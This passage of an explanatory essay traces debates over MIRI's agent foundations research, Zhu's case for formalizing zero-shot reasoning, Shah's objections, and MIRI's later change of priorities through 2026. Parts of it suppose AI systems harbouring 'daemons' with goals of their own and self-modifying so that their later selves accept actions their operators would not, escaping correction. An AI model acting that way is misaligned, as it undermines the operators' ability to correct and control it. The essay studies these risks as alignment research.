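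Zhu didn't expect humanity to keep refusing to build such a system, because people would always have incentives to build more powerful AI, and keeping humans involved would slow the improvement down. Even a competent world government with superintelligent AI to enforce the rules would probably fail to stop every rogue actor for a billion years.

Zhu also did not expect training to produce zero-shot reasoning, because people have too few examples of it to show an AI, and an AI can be good at something without knowing exactly what it means to do it correctly. Newton was extremely good at mathematics without a formal definition of proof. The one alternative Zhu saw was corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its operators stay in control, which might turn out to be robust and simple enough for a system to learn. If corrigible systems also became more corrigible as they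 grew more powerful, and reliably kept out daemons (the forum's term at the time for unintended subprocesses inside an AI that pursue goals of their own), Zhu would be happy to let one improve itself without the formal theory. Zhu thought it unlikely that all these conditions would hold.

Zhu put rough numbers on these beliefs:

- about 20% that people need to formalize zero-shot reasoning before they can build AGI systems that enable a "pivotal act", the forum's term for a single action that greatly improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI;
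- about 85% that they need to do so before building a recursively self-improving AI that is *knowably* safe;
- about 70% that progress on zero-shot reasoning would lead to progress on related topics such as corrigibility and preventing daemons.

Zhu thought the first really useful AGI would probably not need the theory, so the case for working on it in 2018 depended on how soon recursive self-improvement would follow. The 85% estimate is less striking than it looks, because a knowably safe system is one that people can justifiably be very confident about before they run it, which is close to the definition of zero-shot reasoning. The estimate doesn't cover how likely an AI would be to turn out safe without such confidence.

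Zhu didn't expect the formal theory to be ready in time, but thought early progress would make the problem more prestigious and easier to explain, so that the major players might agree to wait for a solution. As grounds for optimism, Zhu listed what people had formalized over the past century or so, including logic, computation, information and causality, along with MIRI's advances in logical uncertainty and decision theory. A commenter objected that this sounded too optimistic, because researchers were still very confused about what probabilities are and decision theory had mostly stalled about eight years earlier. Zhu replied that "substantial progress" had meant real and useful progress, not a large share of what was needed, and that most of the examples dated from the early to mid-1900s, so at that rate the rest might take at least another century. The commenter then saw no real disagreement.

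### Shah's objections

Shah thought Zhu was picturing an AI that maximizes a utility function, an exact measure of how good each outcome is, so that a botched change might point it in a random direction. Shah didn't expect powerful systems to work this way. In his view, a bad change to one component would probably make a powerful system worse at its job, but the system would still be competent enough to notice and undo the change. His example was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, one version of which learned to beat humans despite a serious bug. Elsewhere in the same newsletter, though, Shah called this "not encouraging for safety".

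Another commenter doubted that an AI would always notice. Eurisko, an early program that could modify itself, sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it. Shah answered that a sensible AI would be very careful and would first test a change on a copy of itself. The commenter thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that an AI might be able to change itself before it realized it needed one. It might, for example, make a change it thinks affects only its actions, without seeing that its future self will no longer mind those actions. The commenter and Shah both regarded this as a crux, and Zhu shared the commenter's intuition when the changes are complex enough. The Dota bug doesn't help much here, because everyone can see who wins a game. A change to an AI's standards also changes how it will later judge that change,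 and a test on a copy would catch the problem only if the AI knew what to look for.

Zhu replied to Shah that the main worry was daemons, not random changes of goal, and that an AI able to verify the correctness and security of its own code would be almost impossible for them to exploit. Shah compared this to killing a fly with a bazooka and asked why researchers shouldn't work on daemons directly. He also pointed to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Solomonoff induction has strong guarantees, but researchers still expect daemons to arise in it. Zhu answered that it leaves out the daemons that arise because a real AI is part of the world it reasons about, but agreed that daemons need separate research and that zero-shot reasoning wouldn't be enough. Zhu now claimed only that zero-shot reasoning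 might be critical against one class of daemons. Shah still didn't see how it would help.

They came closer to agreeing about planning. Zhu had asked how anyone could build a spacecraft that explores distant galaxies for a billion years without a critical malfunction. Shah suggested putting a general intelligence on board and letting it keep correcting its course. Zhu agreed, and said zero-shot reasoning was mostly for ensuring that none of the millions or billions of corrections introduces a critical error. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an irreparable error, the chance of making a million corrections without one is about 37%. Shah asked why the risk should be so high without zero-shot reasoning, and why people couldn't spend part of the first 10,000 years reducing it. He would rather build an AI that helps people do what they want and keeps learning from them, so that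 humans can correct it.

Shah also expected early AI systems to help with whatever philosophy later ones needed. Zhu had been sceptical of this in the post, because turning vague philosophical intuitions into formal theories seemed about as hard as any task an AI could face. But in the thread Zhu conceded that if the first AGI doesn't improve itself explosively, humanity could agree to solve zero-shot reasoning before building one that does, perhaps with the first one's help. In that case nobody would need to worry about the problem in 2018. Zhu gave such an agreement a 50% chance, assuming reasonable international coordination on AGI. Zhu thought the main reason to start early was to give the idea more legitimacy by the time governments came to decide.

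This is a much weaker case than the one in the post, because the research would be valuable largely for its effect on politics. Shah said he would be surprised if formalizing zero-shot reasoning were the right way to persuade governments. He was generally more hopeful than Zhu. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional effort from people now concerned with the long-term future.

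When Zhu asked where they still disagreed, Shah mentioned how quickly AI would improve, how useful early systems would be and what daemons are. He also questioned how far to trust long chains of reasoning built on soft, intuitive concepts, or intuitions about tasks that take more than about a century.

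## From late 2018 to 2026: MIRI changes priorities, and what remains of the reading

A few months after Zhu's second version, MIRI published several explanations of its research. They mostly match what the commenter had told Zhu, that the research aimed at understanding rather than verification. But they also include an argument much like Zhu's for getting things right without trial and error.

### MIRI's explanations of late 2018

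In October 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It extends the April commenter's rocket analogy to a world where people want to reach the Moon. Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso can't see how this would help a pilot, since nobody plans to fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth replies that he is assuming too direct a connection between the mathematics and future designs. She says anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

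Beth is trying to get the chance of success above roughly zero, not to raise it from 99% to 100%. The designers of Zhu's 20-part plan, by contrast, had a complete plan and had misjudged three parts of it. But Beth shares Zhu's doubts about iteration. She worries that steering fins may stop working high up, so that a badly aimed rocket couldn't turn around. She also thinks a proposal has no real chance unless someone can argue rigorously that it would work in a simplified world.

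When Alfonso complains that this sounds like philosophy, Beth says he can call new mathematical frameworks "philosophical" if he likes, but that they have little in common with speculation about the heavens. Zhu could accept that description, but it doesn't support the "meta" in "metaphilosophy", because Beth is studying trajectories, not how people philosophize.

MIRI's *2018 Update*, published in November under Soares's name, called the aim "deconfusion". Soares described this as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten he was as confused about it as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but by 20 he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He also mentioned Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to three lines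 of mathematics. Zhu had similarly said in July that formal ideas are much easier to communicate than intuitions.

Zhu and Soares differed over logical induction. Zhu had said critics should look at the criterion instead of the algorithm. Soares said he was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could do a few years earlier. No particular algorithm or theorem in the paper was what excited him. He called the result an interesting hint about how real AI systems might reason. If so, it hardly matters to MIRI that the criterion fails to capture epistemic pits exactly. But it is also harder to tell whether research of this kind is succeeding than it was under Zhu's reading, which gave the research a purpose that people could check. Soares admitted that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract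 arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

### A pit that more thinking doesn't fix

The third explanation was a series of posts on embedded agency, which MIRI also released as a paper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head. Existing theories of rational action, including AIXI, describe agents like Alexei. Emmy is part of the world she acts in. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and she also has to reason about her own decisions and thinking.

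One of their examples shows how badly Emmy's position can confuse a reasoner. In it, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

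Given enough time, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. It does so because it can prove the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, and the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent's formal system can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

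Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can't escape the error by learning or thinking more, so it looks very much like one of Zhu's permanent pits. The example supports Zhu's general idea that agent foundations is partly about such pits. It also gives another reason to doubt that the logical induction criterion captures them. The statement is provable, so a trader who bet against it would lose money, and the agent goes wrong in using it to choose an action.

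Demski and Garrabrant also explain why testing can't settle whether a program is safe. Suppose a program must print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and people can't understand the code, so they can only watch it run. Of all the programs of the same length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so, and people would have to watch for that long to be certain. That time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. The argument supports the distinction Zhu drew in July between failing to find an error and having a positive reason to think there is none. However, it concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, and testing may still provide good evidence about the much narrower range of systems that people build.

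Demski and Garrabrant agree with the April commenter about the purpose of the research. They don't expect a future AI to cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals", and mostly don't try to connect each problem to a particular failure. They compare agent foundations to science, and more applied safety research to engineering. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the series, says that today's basic concepts of agency seem to be wrong, and raises the worry that developers who still use them when they build powerful systems will be in a bad position. Better concepts should help those developers analyse their systems' internal properties and be confident about how the systems will behave. This is fairly close to what Zhu wanted from verification, except that it doesn't involve proofs.

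### Why MIRI moved on

By the time Zhu wrote about agent foundations, it was no longer MIRI's main priority. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff said they had come to expect AGI sooner. That year MIRI began a separate, engineering-heavy programme, which took up most of its attention until 2020.

In the new programme, researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The researchers hoped to find an alternative that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept most of the results private, and agent foundations remained a major focus.

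In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He wasn't sure whether they had carried out the programme badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that it was scaling the programme back.

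At least one forum reader took this to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee explained that it wasn't. The most interesting public work that MIRI listed for 2020 was on related problems. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size but did not try to expand it.

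The larger change came in 2023, and MIRI explained it in January 2024 in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would now probably put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had proved more willing to listen. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better.

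A footnote adds that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought people should attempt technical alignment with their current intelligence. They wanted humanity to become smarter first, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and have the enhanced people work on alignment. This fits Zhu's low opinion of human reasoning, but not Zhu's fear of what most people would do with vastly greater powers. The enhancement could be far smaller than a quadrillionfold increase, and many enhanced people could keep each other in check. But the plan still depends on their judgement improving along with their intelligence.

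Not everyone agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theories that could support safety standards. A forum commenter thought that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein discarded the idea of absolute rest. This argument is a fair objection to giving up on the research altogether, but a less persuasive reason to expect a breakthrough within the few years MIRI thought might remain.

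In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated the agent foundations team as part of the change, and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said that it still supported some alignment research, but that the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

MIRI explained these decisions by saying that research was too slow and that events had overtaken it, not that agent foundations had been a mistake. One employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is a limited success given the original aim of preparing AI developers before they build AGI, because people can adopt a concept in discussion without using it to build anything.

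### What researchers now say it is for

Researchers outside MIRI have continued the work and still have trouble explaining it. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair describes the aim as understanding agents, a real phenomenon, almost entirely through mathematics. Altair reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. The powerful agents that the research is about don't exist yet, and Altair thinks current AI models don't show the phenomenon.

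Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing needed some experience of computing, but probably didn't run experiments to write his 1936 paper on it. Once he had found the right definition, he and others could deduce a great deal without building anything. Altair hopes to find similarly natural definitions of concepts such as a corrigible agent, prove theorems about them and so help people build safe systems. This is closer to Zhu's April account than MIRI's talk of deconfusion is, because Altair expects the definitions themselves to be useful. But the hard part for Altair is still working out which mathematical objects are right.

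A commenter who doesn't work on AI safety argued that most elegant mathematics never has any practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. The commenter added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that researchers can study existing agents, namely humans and current AI models. The commenter questioned why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it can't explain either of these. The commenter particularly wanted to know which aspects of human behaviour fit the theory and which don't, and thought finding out would require data.

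Another commenter defended the approach by listing concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. The commenter argued that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the few conceptual successes have been extremely valuable. The critic answered that the successful theories had needed experiments to correct them, and that the defender was conflating philosophy with mathematics.

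The dispute also concerns Zhu's reading, because Zhu had described philosophy as a kind of science in which people's intuitions are the data. Altair relies on similar data, the understanding of agents that people gain from ordinary life and from talking to each other. The critic's question about humans suggests that people's intuitions about agency could be clear and widely shared, yet still be wrong about how any actual agent works. Some researchers in the field want theories that make testable predictions about current systems, and such theories would answer much of the objection.

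*Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), a reply to Altair, notes that the nature of the field is still unsettled. It quotes the mission of the research group Dovetail, which is to use foundational mathematics to understand AI agents and help humanity develop powerful AI safely. Neither this mission nor Altair's account makes philosophical reasoning the object of study.

One forum comment, which draws on Kosoy's work, does suggest how researchers might study it, though its ideas are so far only proposals. An agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking could be a special case of a system learning how to learn. An agent might also learn to translate some of its intuitive knowledge, such as its knowledge of its own values, into a formal language. Zhu said philosophers do almost exactly this when they look for definitions that fit their intuitions.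 A mathematical theory of such an agent would come much closer to formalizing metaphilosophy than logical induction does, because it would describe how a reasoner arrives at a definition.

### Philosophical competence as its own subject

Dai's question of how to make an AI good at philosophy has received much less attention. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai said he had made little progress alone and asked why virtually nobody else was working on AI's philosophical competence, even as AGI came closer and other areas of AI safety attracted money and talent. If Zhu had been right that MIRI's agent foundations team was formalizing metaphilosophy in Dai's sense of the word, the team would have been an obvious exception.

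AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is a later attempt to define the subject. It treats philosophical reasoning as the kind of thinking people need in any field whose basic concepts aren't yet settled. On this account, philosophy as a discipline applies that reasoning to reality as a whole. Wisdom is a set of higher-level rules of thumb for judging other rules of thumb by predicting what would happen in the real world if an agent followed them.

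This separates two abilities that Zhu had combined in "metaphilosophical competence". An agent could be good at finding new concepts but bad at foreseeing where its own habits of thought will lead, and so might still cause the irreversible catastrophes Zhu feared. The definition of wisdom would be hard to turn into a specification like the logical induction criterion, because someone would have to say which consequences matter and how far ahead to predict them.

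### Zhu's July estimates in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems, with computer-checked proofs, and were doing a growing share of AI research. They did so without the formal theory of reasoning that Zhu wanted.

This bears most directly on Zhu's doubt that training could make an AI better than people at zero-shot reasoning. Zhu thought people have too few good examples to show it. That shortage matters much less in mathematics. A proof checker can accept or reject an argument unlike any a human has written, so a system can learn from its own attempts.

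But Zhu had already named mathematics, along with software, as one of the limited fields in which formal verification gives an exact account of sound reasoning. The results show that an AI can overtake people in such a field, but not that it can do the same for real-world plans, which no program can check in this way. If anything, they illustrate how much progress is possible once somebody has formalized what counts as correct. AI research isn't a counterexample either, because most of it proceeds by experiment, and researchers can run another experiment when one fails. Zhu called this few-shot reasoning.

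Proving a theorem is also different from turning a vague concept into an exact one. An AI that proves a well-known conjecture starts from a statement that someone else has made precise, whereas the inventors of logical induction had to decide what to prove. A strong AI prover could now help with much of that work, for example by quickly showing which desired properties conflict or which follow from a proposed criterion. But it could not show by proof alone whether a reasoner who may be badly wrong on any particular day should count as a good one. AI's success at proving theorems is therefore only weak evidence about how soon it will be able to formalize concepts like this.

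Zhu's numerical estimates are harder to judge. Zhu gave a 20% chance that people would need the theory before AGI could enable a pivotal act. The systems of 2026 became very useful without the theory, as one would expect if a pivotal act doesn't require it, but nobody has used one for a pivotal act. The 85% estimate concerned a *knowably* safe AI that improves itself recursively. AI that does part of the research under human direction isn't yet such a system, and its usefulness doesn't show that recursive self-improvement would be safe.

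Zhu's estimate of the chance of a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to AI far beyond human ability, now matters more. In *Another take on agent foundations* (2018), Zhu put it at only about 20%. This was the case in which early work on zero-shot reasoning would most likely be unhelpful. Zhu put the chance of a safe intelligence explosion at about 80% if takeoff was slow and countries coordinated after the first AGI. AI's share of AI research has grown over time, which fits a gradual transition better than a sudden one, although the pace could still change sharply.

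Zhu's remaining argument for starting early was that progress on the theory would help persuade governments to wait. MIRI has since made that request of governments without the theory. It attributed their new interest to the release of ChatGPT, public statements by well-known AI scientists and a wider change in public discussion. This supports Shah's doubt that formalizing zero-shot reasoning was the way to persuade them.
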